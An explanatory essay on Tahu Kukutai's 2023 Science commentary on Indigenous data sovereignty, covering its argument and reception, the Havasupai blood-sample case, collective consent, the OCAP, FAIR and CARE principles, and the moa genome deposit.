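# Tahu Kukutai's 2023 Science article on Indigenous data sovereignty

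## What the article says and how it was received

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claimed right of Indigenous peoples to control the collection, access, use and reuse of information about themselves, their knowledge and their lands. Networks of Indigenous researchers and community members now press this claim in the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Australia, the Pacific and Scandinavia. On 1 December 2023, *Science* published a short commentary on the subject by Tahu Kukutai, a Māori demographer. *Indigenous data sovereignty* (Kukutai, 2023), subtitled "A new take on an old theme", argues that Indigenous peoples' old struggle for sovereignty now extends to data.

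The article is in volume 382, issue 6674 of *Science*, and the University of Waikato's *Our Research* page gives its article number as eadl4664. It is roughly a thousand words long and has no new data and no methods. Instead of a reference list, it has about thirty web links to UN documents, journal papers, book chapters and the networks' own sites.

The 2023 article probably ran in the journal's "Expert Voices" column, though this is unconfirmed. Scoop's *Māori Concerns About Misuse Of Facial Recognition Technology Highlighted In Science*, a press release from April 2025, describes Kukutai as a regular contributor to that column. She had published at least four commentaries in *Science* by then, so the description very likely covers the 2023 article. But the release is about the latest of the four, and the copy of the 2023 article on the University of Waikato's website has neither a column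 label nor a statement about peer review. A library record for the 2025 commentary, Kukutai's *Protecting pieces of us* (2025), classes it as "Editorial Material", a label for comment rather than research. It seems safest to read the 2023 article as expert opinion too, which outside referees may never have checked. Its factual statements are about as reliable as the sources it links to.

Kukutai is part of the movement she describes. The Spinoff's contributors' page, *Tahu Kukutai, Donna Cormack and Chris Cormack*, describes her as a professor of demography at the University of Waikato who specialises in Māori and Indigenous population research. According to the same page, she helped to found two of the groups that the article describes: the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which is the movement's international umbrella group, and Te Mana Raraunga, its Māori network. With John Taylor she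 edited *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda* (2016), the book that later authors commonly cite for the concept. Readers of the article could easily miss her connection to New Zealand's Māori Data Governance Model, a 2023 framework for public agencies. She credits it to "Māori data experts", but *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the work of Kukutai and co-authors. None of this counts against what she says, but she writes as an insider, and the article is partly a manifesto that calls the movement "a rallying cry" in its second sentence.

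### The terms

Kukutai writes of rights over data that "derive from" Indigenous peoples and that pertain to "Nation membership, knowledge systems, customs, or territories", but she does not define Indigenous data. The term means information in any form that is about, from or connected to Indigenous peoples, their knowledge, lands or environments.

*Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada*, a January 2026 paper on Métis health research, quotes a broad definition of Indigenous data that includes data generated by governments and other institutions, and even information about non-Indigenous individuals who live within Indigenous communities. On this view, data is Indigenous because of its connection to a people, regardless of who collected it or who stores it. A health ministry's hospital records can be Indigenous data, and so can a river survey.

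Indigenous data sovereignty, as Brown and colleagues describe it, means that data should be subject to the laws of the Indigenous people it relates to, rather than those of the nation-state where it is located. Kukutai explicitly distinguishes this from the usual meaning of data sovereignty, which is a country's control over data within its borders.

Indigenous data governance is the set of rules and decisions that put Indigenous data sovereignty into effect. Institutions that hold the data can help govern it without having any sovereignty over it. Brown and colleagues say that New Zealand's universities should build structures through which Māori exercise authority over research data, but that sovereignty is a right that institutions "can support but never themselves claim to possess". For example, if a university sets up a Māori committee to approve access to old interviews, the committee's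 procedures are governance. The committee exercises a right that belongs to the people the interviews concern, and the university has not granted that right.

Two legal texts support the claim. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognises rights that Indigenous peoples hold as groups as well as individually, and the movement bases its international case largely on it. Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown that New Zealanders treat as their country's founding document. Kukutai cites the Declaration by name but refers to Te Tiriti only indirectly, when she mentions domestic treaties and a "treaty-based" agreement between the national tribal forum and New Zealand's statistics office.

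### The argument

The article moves quickly and has no headings. Laid out in order, Kukutai's case has seven steps.

1. Indigenous peoples have struggled for sovereignty for a long time. They number an estimated 476 million, about 6% of the world's population, yet they make up about 20% of its extreme poor. Kukutai ties this to colonial legacies of racism, land dispossession and the suppression of languages and cultures. The true population is unknown, because many governments do not identify Indigenous people separately in their censuses. (So the headline figure is itself an example of a data problem.)

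2. Datafication, the conversion of more and more of life into data, exposes them to new forms of exploitation. Researchers misused Indigenous people's data well before this, and she points to a well-known case over DNA samples from the Havasupai tribe. Her claim is that big data, open data and new data technologies have "greatly amplified" the risk. She gives no figures for the increase.

3. A movement has formed in response, and most of its networks have written their own principles, guidelines and tools. First Nations in Canada began with the OCAP principles, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance followed with the CARE principles. Several outside bodies have adopted or affirmed CARE, among them the Research Data Alliance, and it also features in UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science.

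4. The movement's ethic is one of stewardship by the group and across generations. Kukutai contrasts it with data justice movements, which in her account tend to concentrate on the rights of individuals. She also presents it as old practice. The winter counts of the northern plains tribes (yearly records of events) and the voyaging and astronomical traditions of the Pacific were ways of collecting and passing on information, and cultural protocols governed who could store, share and use it. From this she draws the need for free, prior and informed consent: agreement that a community gives without pressure, before an activity starts and with full knowledge of it. The consent should cover later uses of the data too, "by humans and machines".

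5. Few legal mechanisms let Indigenous peoples control their information directly or benefit from it. New Zealand has the Māori Data Governance Model, but agencies had not fully implemented it when she wrote and no legislation stood behind it. Canada had put considerable money into a network of regional First Nations data centres. It also had a statute on the UN Declaration, which gave First Nations something with which to hold the government to account.

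6. The movement's promise may therefore lie more in "bottom-up collective action and innovation" than in regulation. Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a small Māori radio station that built its own speech-to-text engine for the Māori language. She also mentions Indigenous projects to develop data storage that gives users and communities more privacy and control.

7. Many of the values behind the movement have wider relevance for the ethical use of anyone's data.

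The article's links let a reader check most of its factual claims, which cover population and poverty figures, the adoption of CARE and the state of the law in two countries. Kukutai's preference for community action over regulation is a forecast, which she hedges with a "may". She supports it with a handful of successes but doesn't say how many community projects failed or ran out of money. Her final claim, about everyone else's data, could well be right, but she states it in one sentence and gives no argument for it.

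The article touches on artificial intelligence in the remark about machines, the mention of the speech engine, and a line reporting that Te Hiku Media had accused OpenAI and the language-services company Lionbridge of misappropriating Māori language data. It does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence".

### Citations and responses

The article has drawn little traceable response, and the citations found agree with it. Two works from mid-2024 cite a "Kukutai, 2023" in terms that fit the article. The reference is probably to this article, but Kukutai also co-wrote other publications that year.

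*Technologische Perspektive der digitalen Souveränität* (Stürmer, 2024) is a report to the Swiss foreign ministry, written in preparation for a national strategy on digital sovereignty. Stürmer's glossary distinguishes Indigenous data sovereignty from half a dozen related terms and defines it as self-determination over the release and use of Indigenous people's data, citing the 2016 book and "Kukutai, 2023" together. He cites her again on the movement's importance. He cites her approvingly, but her work has little influence on the report. Stürmer discusses the subject under the heading of the United Nations, and none of the thirteen measures he recommends to the Swiss government is about Indigenous data. His working definition of digital sovereignty also gives control to the state or the organisation, which is close to the assumption Kukutai set out to challenge, and he does not address this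 disagreement.

The other, *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024), is a paper on language technology in Brazil. It cites "Kukutai, 2023", with two other works, for the observation that discussion of Indigenous data sovereignty is growing. The researchers trained translation models on material in Brazilian Indigenous languages, and they do not share the data drawn from dictionaries and other linguistic sources without the permission of the communities concerned. They also used Bible translations in 39 languages. They regard these texts as potentially "toxic" because of the part churches played in colonisation, and say that no deployed system should use them unless the community explicitly agrees. This is close to the consent that Kukutai asks for, but the researchers trace their safeguards to their own 2023 protocols rather than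 to her article.

More recent work on AI and Indigenous data cites Kukutai's other writing, where one might have expected the article. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding representations of Indigenous Knowledge in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic, and cites the opening chapter of the 2016 book. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* (Khan, Bear and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 paper on artificial intelligence by Maggie Walter and Kukutai. It also quotes, from another source, a definition of Indigenous data sovereignty almost identical to the wording in the *Science* article. That wording is common in the field, so even an author who cites the article for its definition may have learned the idea elsewhere.

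Two papers are too few to show how often researchers in general leave the article uncited, and a full citation count might show a different pattern. But the omission makes sense, because the article is a summary for outsiders and specialists have longer and earlier works to cite.

Searches for the article's title and DOI found no rebuttal, published letter or news story about it, but these limited searches could have missed a reply under an unrelated title. The lack of responses is little indication of whether readers were persuaded. The article is a thousand-word commentary without new data, so critics have no result to re-analyse, and someone who rejects collective rights over data would be more likely to argue with the book or the CARE principles.

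Some of the follow-up came from Kukutai herself. In a 2024 paper for a UN expert seminar on Indigenous peoples' right to data, Kukutai reduced what the networks have in common to five features:

- a focus on self-determination and the wellbeing of future generations
- a grounding in treaties or human rights instruments
- the recognition of data as a cultural resource
- an emphasis on collective rights
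- the use of Indigenous values as the basis of good governance

Everything on that list is already in the *Science* article. What drops out is the judgement that community action may achieve more than regulation.

She also wrote three more commentaries for *Science*, each on a narrower part of the subject. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, published on 4 April 2024, discusses the limits of individual data rights and links to the 2023 article. Brown and colleagues cite the 2024 commentary as an example of Māori tribal groups practising data sovereignty in their own ways.

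In August 2024 Kukutai and Amanda Black of Lincoln University wrote about genomic data from non-human species. The press did cover this one, in Scoop's *Researchers Make The Case For Extending Indigenous Data Sovereignty In Science* and Te Ao Māori News' *Māori duo advocates for indigenous data sovereignty in prestigious science journal* (2024). Both quoted Black's remark that, "contrary to popular belief", Māori data sovereignty does not mean that data "gets locked away". She was evidently answering an objection she had met. That objection is the closest thing to dissent surrounding these commentaries, though it is aimed at the movement in general and not at the 2023 article. The last of the three, published on 10 April 2025, was the commentary on facial recognition and other biometric technologies.

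## Why the article treats data as a matter of sovereignty

Data sovereignty usually means a country's control over data within its borders. Under a matching policy called data localisation, a state requires companies to keep data in the country so that its law applies. One example, discussed in a 2018 report by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, is China's Cyber Security Law, which restricts transfers of data abroad. Kukutai calls this notion of sovereignty "narrow". She places authority with the people the data concern and does not assume that the state is the rightful holder of power.

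Suppose a Māori tribe's health records are stored on an American company's server in Auckland. The records have not left New Zealand and New Zealand law applies to them, so the arrangement satisfies data localisation. But if the health ministry and the company decided without the tribe who can see the records and whether the company can use them to develop a product, the arrangement does not meet the standard of Indigenous data sovereignty. That would be true even if a New Zealand company owned the server. The tribe could instead rent storage in Sydney, hold the encryption keys and set its own access rules. That would break a localisation rule but come closer to what Kukutai wants, although the tribe would have to deal with Australian courts.

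For support, Kukutai quotes the same Special Rapporteur, who described data as a "cultural, strategic and economic resource" for Indigenous peoples and wanted governments and corporations to recognise their "inherent sovereignty" over it. She writes that the Rapporteur "called on" them to do so, but the report uses the milder "encourages". The report's passage on Indigenous data also cites Kukutai's earlier work, so it shows that a UN expert accepted the movement's position but is weak as independent confirmation.

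The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, went further by affirming Indigenous data sovereignty as a right in a 2025 draft study, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*. It cited the 2018 report and a presentation by Kukutai. The experts find rights over data "implied" in many articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which suggests that no single article spells them out.

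### The old theme

Kukutai's subtitle refers to a historical argument, which she makes in passing. It has four premises.

The first premise is that Indigenous peoples governed their own information before colonisation. The winter counts of the northern plains tribes had a picture for each year, and a keeper looked after the record and could recount the events. Pacific navigators memorised the paths of stars and taught them to the next generation. Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, refers to "age-old systems and protocols" among Māori for protecting and sharing collective knowledge. A few examples cannot establish how thousands of different peoples handled information, but the argument probably doesn't need them to, because a people that kept no records before colonisation would have as good a claim to a say over its hospital records today. The premise instead counters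 the suspicion that the movement has presented a modern idea about data as tradition.

The second premise, that colonisers took land and suppressed knowledge, is the least controversial. Katharina Ruckstuhl, a scholar from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu, connects it to data through the Doctrine of Discovery, which Chief Justice Marshall of the US Supreme Court outlined in 1823. Under this doctrine, a colonising power gained title to land by "discovering" it, and the inhabitants kept only a right to occupy it. Ruckstuhl reports that some Indigenous scholars see the doctrine as still part of the background to law and policy in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. If they are right, Indigenous claims over land and data both conflict with the legal assumption that final authority lies with the state.

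Third, governments and researchers took data from the peoples they had colonised. The Expert Mechanism writes that official statistics have historically gone together with structural discrimination. Kukutai's example from research is the Havasupai case. The fourth premise, that today's data industry repeats this pattern on a larger scale, is the most open to dispute.

### The Havasupai case

The article covers the Havasupai case in half a sentence. The fullest dated account is the Arizona Court of Appeals' 2008 opinion in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents*. The judges took most of their facts from an investigation commissioned by the university system and, as the procedure required at that stage, read them in the plaintiffs' favour.

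The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people whose village is at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had studied the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately she prepared a successful grant application to study the disorder among them.

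The tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, and the researchers began drawing blood the next month. The court says they had taken samples from more than 200 people by 1992. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the number at about 400 by 1994.

The dispute centers on what the donors agreed to. Sterling (2011), in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*, reports that about 100 of them signed a form allowing the university to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Read literally, this covers schizophrenia, but the donors believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. Most had not finished high school, and for many English was a second language. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes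 that the university's ethics board had approved studies of both conditions, while participants alleged that the researchers had never made the schizophrenia work clear to them.

In November 1991 Markow reported in a paper that the Havasupai varied too little genetically for genes to explain who had diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the tribe's blood samples, in at least four doctoral dissertations and several papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

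Martin learned of the continuing work in 2002 and complained to the university the following year. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended the defence of one of the dissertations and asked what permission the student had to use the blood, but got no clear answer. On 9 May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

Tilousi and 51 others sued in February 2004, and the tribe filed its own suit in March. The tribe had offered to settle for $50 million and the individuals for $10 million. A trial judge dismissed both suits because the plaintiffs' formal notices lacked facts to support those sums, but the Court of Appeals revived them on that procedural point in November 2008. The parties settled before trial on 20 April 2010, for $700,000 paid to 41 members (Mello and Wolf, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, 2010). The settlement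 also included a formal apology, the return of the blood samples, scholarships, and a shared effort to raise money for a clinic and a high school (joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010). The university had reportedly spent $1.7 million on its defence. Markow maintained that the settlement should not be seen as condemning the researchers.

The case is good evidence that researchers used a community's samples for purposes its members did not think they had permitted. It is harder to say without a trial whether the researchers did so deliberately or through carelessness.

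The Havasupai case also bears on sovereignty in a way Kukutai does not mention. The Havasupai are a federally recognised tribe with their own land, and they immediately used that authority to bar the university. But it gave them no control over blood that was already in laboratories elsewhere. When the tribe tried to sue as a government on behalf of its members, a federal court dismissed that part of the claim, and the money eventually went to individuals. Because the case began in 1990 and concerns blood and a local public university, it supports the third premise but provides little evidence about the fourth.

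### The population and poverty figures

Kukutai correctly reports her figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The ILO (2019) estimated that there were 476.6 million Indigenous people, or 6.2% of the world's population. This is a lower bound, because the ILO could gather data for only 58 of the roughly 90 countries where Indigenous people live. Earlier estimates ran from 300 to 370 million.

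Her comparison of 6% of the population with about 20% of the extreme poor is less sound. The ILO's figure for the extreme poor is 18.7%, and it covers 23 countries where Indigenous people make up 9.3% of the population, so the like-for-like comparison is 9.3% with 18.7%. Taken at face value, 6% and 20% would make an Indigenous person about four times as likely as anyone else to live in extreme poverty. The ILO's rates for those countries, 18.2% for Indigenous people and 6.8% for others, give a ratio just under three. The gap is still very large, and the slip doesn't affect the rest of her argument.

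A bigger qualification is that the 476 million figure counts everyone the principle could cover, which is far more people than the movement's networks now represent. About 70% of these people live in Asia and the Pacific and fewer than 3% in high-income countries, but all the networks Kukutai lists, apart from the Pacific one, are in high-income countries. In much of Asia and Africa the term "Indigenous peoples" is contested, and a group that its government does not recognise as Indigenous has no obvious way to press a claim to Indigenous data.

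Lack of recognition is also one reason many censuses have no question about Indigenous identity and so cannot count Indigenous people. Even where there is a question, the ILO notes that prejudice can lead people not to disclose their identity. Some surveys use language as a substitute, which misses those who no longer speak their people's language.

The Expert Mechanism cites Cameroon, where the most recent census, from 2005, has no breakdown by ethnic group, and where families have difficulty registering Indigenous births because many take place in the forest. It also cites Norway, which chooses not to record Sami identity in its general statistics, partly out of concern for privacy and partly because of past misuse of such data. It reports that other countries now collect more data. Kenya counted members of specific Indigenous peoples for the first time in 2019, and in 2022 Argentina asked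 about the Indigenous identity of every member of a household.

Norway's position shows why Kukutai frames the problem as one of control. When a government doesn't count a people, they have trouble proving that they are poor or badly served. Collecting more data solves that problem, but if the government does it without involving them, it can give them more reason to worry about what officials will do with a list of their members.

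### Is taking data like taking land?

Kukutai uses the phrase "data colonialism" without defining it, and links to an interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, the scholars most closely associated with it. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue that the large-scale extraction of data from social life is "a new colonial move". They write that the methods and settings have changed since historical colonialism, but the underlying drive to acquire "territory" and valuable resources has not. Their theory applies to anyone whose life is turned into data by companies, including the descendants of colonisers. Kukutai's argument requires a narrower claim, that peoples who lost land and authority are now losing control over information as well.

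*Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* criticises Couldry and Mejias for having an essentialist idea of colonialism. It argues that they treat colonialism as a fixed thing that can reappear anywhere and neglect the particular historical and material conditions that produced it, especially when they write about China. The objection seems strong against a theory meant to cover the whole world. It has less force against Kukutai, who writes about peoples with a documented colonial history, many of whom still live under the states that colonised them. Ruckstuhl's point about the Doctrine of Discovery also supplies some of the legal history that the critique calls for, though she did not write it as a reply.

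A reviewer for Lawfare raised a different problem with a later book by Mejias and Couldry, *Data Grab*. The reviewer argued that comparing data to land suggests that data exists in a "raw" form, ready for someone to take, when the makers of a dataset decide how to classify the people in it. This point arguably helps Kukutai, because she is objecting to who chooses the categories when she criticizes governments for collecting "deficit" data about Māori, meaning statistics that serve official agendas by recording what Māori lack.

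The most obvious difference between data and land is that data can be copied. A tribe whose health records a company has copied still has those records, whereas a family that loses its farm can no longer grow food there. Kukutai does not discuss this difference, which defeats the comparison with land if the wrong of colonialism lies only in deprivation. The Havasupai kept their DNA but lost the power to decide what researchers would look for in it and publish about them. The Arizona Court of Appeals accepted that this kind of loss can be an injury, writing that invasions of privacy involving tissue samples "naturally give rise to subjective personal injury", even when people gave the samples voluntarily.

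Copying data is harder to reverse than taking something physical. A government can return land, and the university returned the blood, but nobody can take back a finding once others have read it. The Expert Mechanism also warns that digitised records of sacred sites might allow companies or other outsiders to desecrate those sites. Copying data therefore resembles taking land in that people lose control, though they still have the data. Kukutai's argument is mostly about control.

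### Sovereignty without enforcement

Sovereignty usually implies an authority that can make others obey. No Indigenous people can compel a technology company on another continent to delete a file, and few could compel their own government to do so, so a sceptic might say that Kukutai is describing a request rather than sovereignty.

Her best answer is that having a right is different from having the power to enforce it. An occupied country is still sovereign, and its people can call the occupation wrong because they keep that right. The Expert Mechanism takes this view when it calls Indigenous sovereignty "inherent", meaning that it does not depend on a state's permission. On this reading, "Indigenous data sovereignty" is a claim about who ought to decide, and weak enforcement is a reason to press the claim.

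That seems right, but "sovereignty" still implies more control than existing law provides. The only treaty open for ratification that deals specifically with Indigenous peoples' rights, the ILO's Convention No. 169, recognises their wish to control their own institutions "within the framework of the States in which they live". As of 2019 it had 23 parties, home to about 15% of the world's Indigenous people. The Havasupai got their samples back through a settlement with a state university, after six years in federal and state courts. Kukutai seems aware of this gap, since she describes what the movement might achieve against the dominance of large technology companies as "some measure of self-determination".

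## Collective rights, consent and open data

Data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals. A hospital has duties to a person whom its records identify, but those duties largely end once it removes the name, address and any other identifying details. In *Māori Data Sovereignty and Privacy*, Kukutai, Cassim and colleagues (2023) trace this approach to the OECD's 1980 guidelines and note that New Zealand's Privacy Act likewise covers information about an "identifiable individual". Indigenous data sovereignty keeps these individual rights and adds rights that a people holds as a group.

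The addition matters because data can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. For example, an insurer could buy anonymised health records, find a high rate of kidney disease in the valley where a tribe lives, and raise premiums for every resident, including those whose records it never had.

Protecting individuals can also leave a group worse off. Swedish law prohibits processing data that reveals ethnicity. According to a 2019 book chapter that Kukutai co-wrote, Sweden therefore can't provide any significant data on the health of the Sámi, its Indigenous people.

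Kukutai contrasts the Indigenous data sovereignty movement with data justice movements, which she sees as focused on individual rights. The contrast seems too sharp, and it fits the law better than the scholarship. Her privacy paper, from nine months earlier, draws on non-Indigenous scholars who have written about group privacy since the 1970s. In April 2024 she wrote that there was "a growing recognition of the limits to individual data rights", although the idea of collective rights had yet to reach the wider debate about regulation.

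The kind of group may be a more important difference. Much of the work on group privacy concerns groups that an algorithm creates, such as people whose browsing suggests they are short of money. These people don't know one another and can't meet to make decisions, so the most they can expect is protection. Members of a tribe know they belong to it, and many tribes have institutions that can make decisions, so a tribe can ask for authority over its data.

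### OCAP, FAIR and CARE

OCAP dates from 1998, when the committee in charge of a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada agreed on "OCA" and soon added the P. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, explains the letters as follows:

- Ownership: a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- Control: First Nations may seek control over every stage of research that affects them.
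- Access: they must be able to get data about themselves wherever it is, and to decide who else may see it.
- Possession: they have physical control of the data, which lets them assert and protect their ownership.

Possession is the most practical of the OCAP principles, because a community with its own server can refuse a request for data. OCAP applies to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general, and each First Nation may interpret it differently.

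Scientists developed FAIR to address a different problem. They could spend months finding and combining existing datasets. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, proposed that data should be findable (with a unique identifier and a searchable description), accessible (through a standard procedure, which can include a check on permission), interoperable (in shared formats, so that users can combine it with other data) and reusable (with a clear licence and a record of where it came from). They wanted computers as well as people to be able to find and use the data.

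The FAIR principles don't require data to be open. For sensitive data, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend publishing a full description and clear rules for requesting access, even if the data itself stays private. A tribe could list its health survey in a public catalogue, with the year, the topics and an address for requests, and keep the answers on its own server.

CARE began at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, report that the participants compared Indigenous and mainstream frameworks and thought the mainstream ones dealt adequately with the data itself. They therefore wrote about people and purposes:

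- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for example through better services or new enterprises.
- Authority to control: they decide how data represents them and who can use it, and they can get the data they need to govern themselves.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data build respectful relationships, help communities develop skills and infrastructure, and show openly what good has come of it.
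- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and they are the ones who assess benefits and harms, including those of future uses.

CARE also covers whether the people the data came from agreed to its use and benefited from it. The researchers who used Havasupai blood could have satisfied FAIR by cataloguing every sample perfectly and still failed CARE. But good cataloguing also helps with CARE, because a university can't ask a tribe's permission to use records it doesn't know it has. Brown and colleagues point out that New Zealand's universities have no way to track the Māori research data they hold.

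Kukutai's article quotes a complaint that existing open data principles encourage sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". The sentence comes from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, which gives FAIR as the example. Kukutai replaces the example with an ellipsis, and the article never mentions FAIR. The complaint about power is reasonable, but treating FAIR as a demand for openness is misleading. The complaint applies more clearly to the Open Data Charter, an international statement of principles for governments, which defines open data as free for "anyone, anytime, anywhere" to use and redistribute.

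Kukutai lists the Research Data Alliance, UNESCO and the code of ethics of the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies among those that have "affirmed or adopted" CARE. The Alliance's support is not independent, because one of its own interest groups developed CARE. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* now presents CARE as relevant to research beyond Indigenous data, which gives some support to Kukutai's closing remark about everyone else's data.

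It is hard to know what adoption has changed. In *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that nobody had a process for assessing whether a project met CARE, and hoped one might be ready by 2022. Hudson, Carroll and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* that such principles are also "not legally enforceable".

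### When a member and the group disagree

The boldest claim Kukutai cites is that in some data contexts "collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals". It comes from Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), where the preceding sentence calls for balancing individuals' rights, including privacy, with those of their groups. Kukutai leaves that out, so her version sounds harsher than the original. Neither text specifies which contexts these are or who would identify them, but Kukutai lists genomic data among the kinds of data with "a clear collective dimension".

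A woman who belongs to a tribe and has an inherited heart condition might want to put her genome in a public database so that researchers will study it, and her brothers might object. If one faulty copy of a gene causes the condition, anyone who knows who she is can work out that one of her parents probably has that copy too, and that each of her brothers has about an even chance of carrying it. Her genome also contains evidence about ancestry, which might contradict the family's genealogy.

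If individual consent is enough, a woman can put her genome online without her brothers having a say, even though strangers can then learn something about her brothers' heart health.

If the decision is purely collective, the tribe's governing body makes it. If the body refuses, she can't publish her own genome, even if research is her best hope of treatment. If it approves, she can still publish without her brothers' consent, because the tribe's consent is not theirs. A purely collective rule would also let the tribe release the genome of a member who had refused. CARE does not support that, since it recognises both collective and individual rights to consent.

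A shared rule requires both the woman and the tribe to agree. Some tribes in the United States already have such a rule for research. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2022), in *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles*, quote a tribal code that forbids research until every potentially affected "community and individual have approved the research after full disclosure". Read literally, this gives each brother, and perhaps each cousin, a veto, in which case hardly anyone could share a genome. A more workable rule would require only the woman and the tribe to agree, after the tribe had heard from her relatives. In this case the tribe would probably block the public database, but it could give her most of what she wanted by accepting a controlled one, open to heart researchers who promise not to study ancestry or trace relatives.

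The shared rule favours refusal, because a single "no" is enough. The best defence is that a tribe can reverse a refusal next year, whereas nobody can recall a genome that others have downloaded, though this is little comfort to someone who is ill now. On balance, the shared rule seems right for genomes, but it would be excessive for data that reveals little about anyone else, such as the woman's own step counts. The "prevail" sentence is defensible if it means a group can sometimes stop a member from publishing data about everyone, but much harder to defend if it gives the group a general power over members' data.

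In the best-known real conflict, the collective interest favoured disclosure. In 2021 Te Pou Matakana, a Māori health organisation, asked New Zealand's Ministry of Health for the contact details and vaccination status of individual Māori in the North Island, to reach people who still needed a COVID-19 vaccine. At one point 58.1% of Māori had received a second dose, compared with 80.4% of the rest of the population. The ministry refused twice on privacy grounds, and the High Court set aside both refusals. The ministry then released the data on the condition, among others, that it later be deleted. Lady Tureiti Moxon, who gave evidence, said that if data is a taonga (a treasure), "that taonga must give way to life and health". Kukutai and colleagues think the rulings leave the balance between individual and collective rights largely unresolved.

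Any collective rule also needs someone to speak for the group. Māori belong to families, subtribes and tribes, each of which might claim a say, and a council may not represent the dissenters among its people. In 2011, New Zealand's Law Commission recorded questions about how tribal authorities govern the personal information they hold. A supporter could reply that every government speaks for people who disagree with it, and that a tribal council has a better claim to speak for its members than a university ethics board does. That is persuasive where there is one accepted council, but the principles contain no procedure for resolving a dispute between two communities that claim the same data. Kukutai describes a digital "Multiple communities" label for such cases, but it only records that several communities have rights.

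Tribal consent is harder to apply to people with several tribal ties or none. Carroll and colleagues report that about 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands. Moving away doesn't end tribal citizenship, but some of these people identify as Indigenous or have Indigenous ancestors without being citizens of any tribe, so no tribe could consent on their behalf. Carroll and colleagues want other institutions to protect them but don't work out how. If a person's parents come from two different tribes, letting her choose which tribe decides would respect her autonomy, but she could then choose whichever was more likely to agree with her.

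### Consent to later uses

Free, prior and informed consent is the movement's main tool for giving a community a say. Researchers can't pressure the community, for example by making a clinic's funding depend on its answer. They have to ask while the community can still change the plan, and explain the risks and who will see the data. The community can refuse, or agree to only part of a project. Hudson and colleagues treat consent as a continuing relationship from which any party may withdraw.

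Kukutai wants consent to cover later uses "by humans and machines," which is difficult because nobody can fully explain a use that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers can return to the community for each new project, which is slow for both sides, or ask for broad permission at the start, which risks repeating the vague wording of the Havasupai consent form.

Automation makes collective consent harder to manage. A council might have time to review five requests a year, but a program can search thousands of datasets in an afternoon, often with no person involved at the point where permission should be requested. Consent is also harder to withdraw, because deleting a recording from a company's files does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

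Te Mana Raraunga's partial answer is that stronger governance should make up for less specific consent. The community could agree to a broad purpose and appoint a committee to decide on each later use. This seems more realistic than seeking everyone's agreement each time, although it makes the committee's membership more important. In their 2021 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest adding machine-readable labels that record the data's Indigenous origin and show when a user must stop and ask. FAIR could help, since its designers wanted computers to check for limits on consent before using data, but the labels only work in software whose makers have chosen to respect them.

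### The moa genome

Consent can also fail because researchers have obligations to other people. In 2024 an international team published a draft genome of the little bush moa, an extinct flightless bird from New Zealand, using DNA from a fossil bone acquired by the Royal Ontario Museum. Kukutai and Black (2024) recount in *CARE-ing for Indigenous nonhuman genomic data* that the scientists recognised Māori as guardians of the species, so they put the sequence in the Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository, a New Zealand database that controls access on behalf of Indigenous guardians. But they also put it in GenBank, a public American database.

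The copy in GenBank made the New Zealand repository's restrictions pointless, because anyone the repository turned away could download the sequence there. Most users would probably go to GenBank first and never learn that there was anyone to ask for permission. Kukutai and Black conclude that Indigenous control "is often illusory, even when scientists are acting with good intent".

They attribute the GenBank deposit to "Global North" norms and note that funders and journals often require researchers to share data. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, requires this for genomic data. It allows an exception where tribal law forbids broad sharing, but Carroll and colleagues report that some journal editors have still asked researchers to deposit data they had agreed with a tribe not to share.

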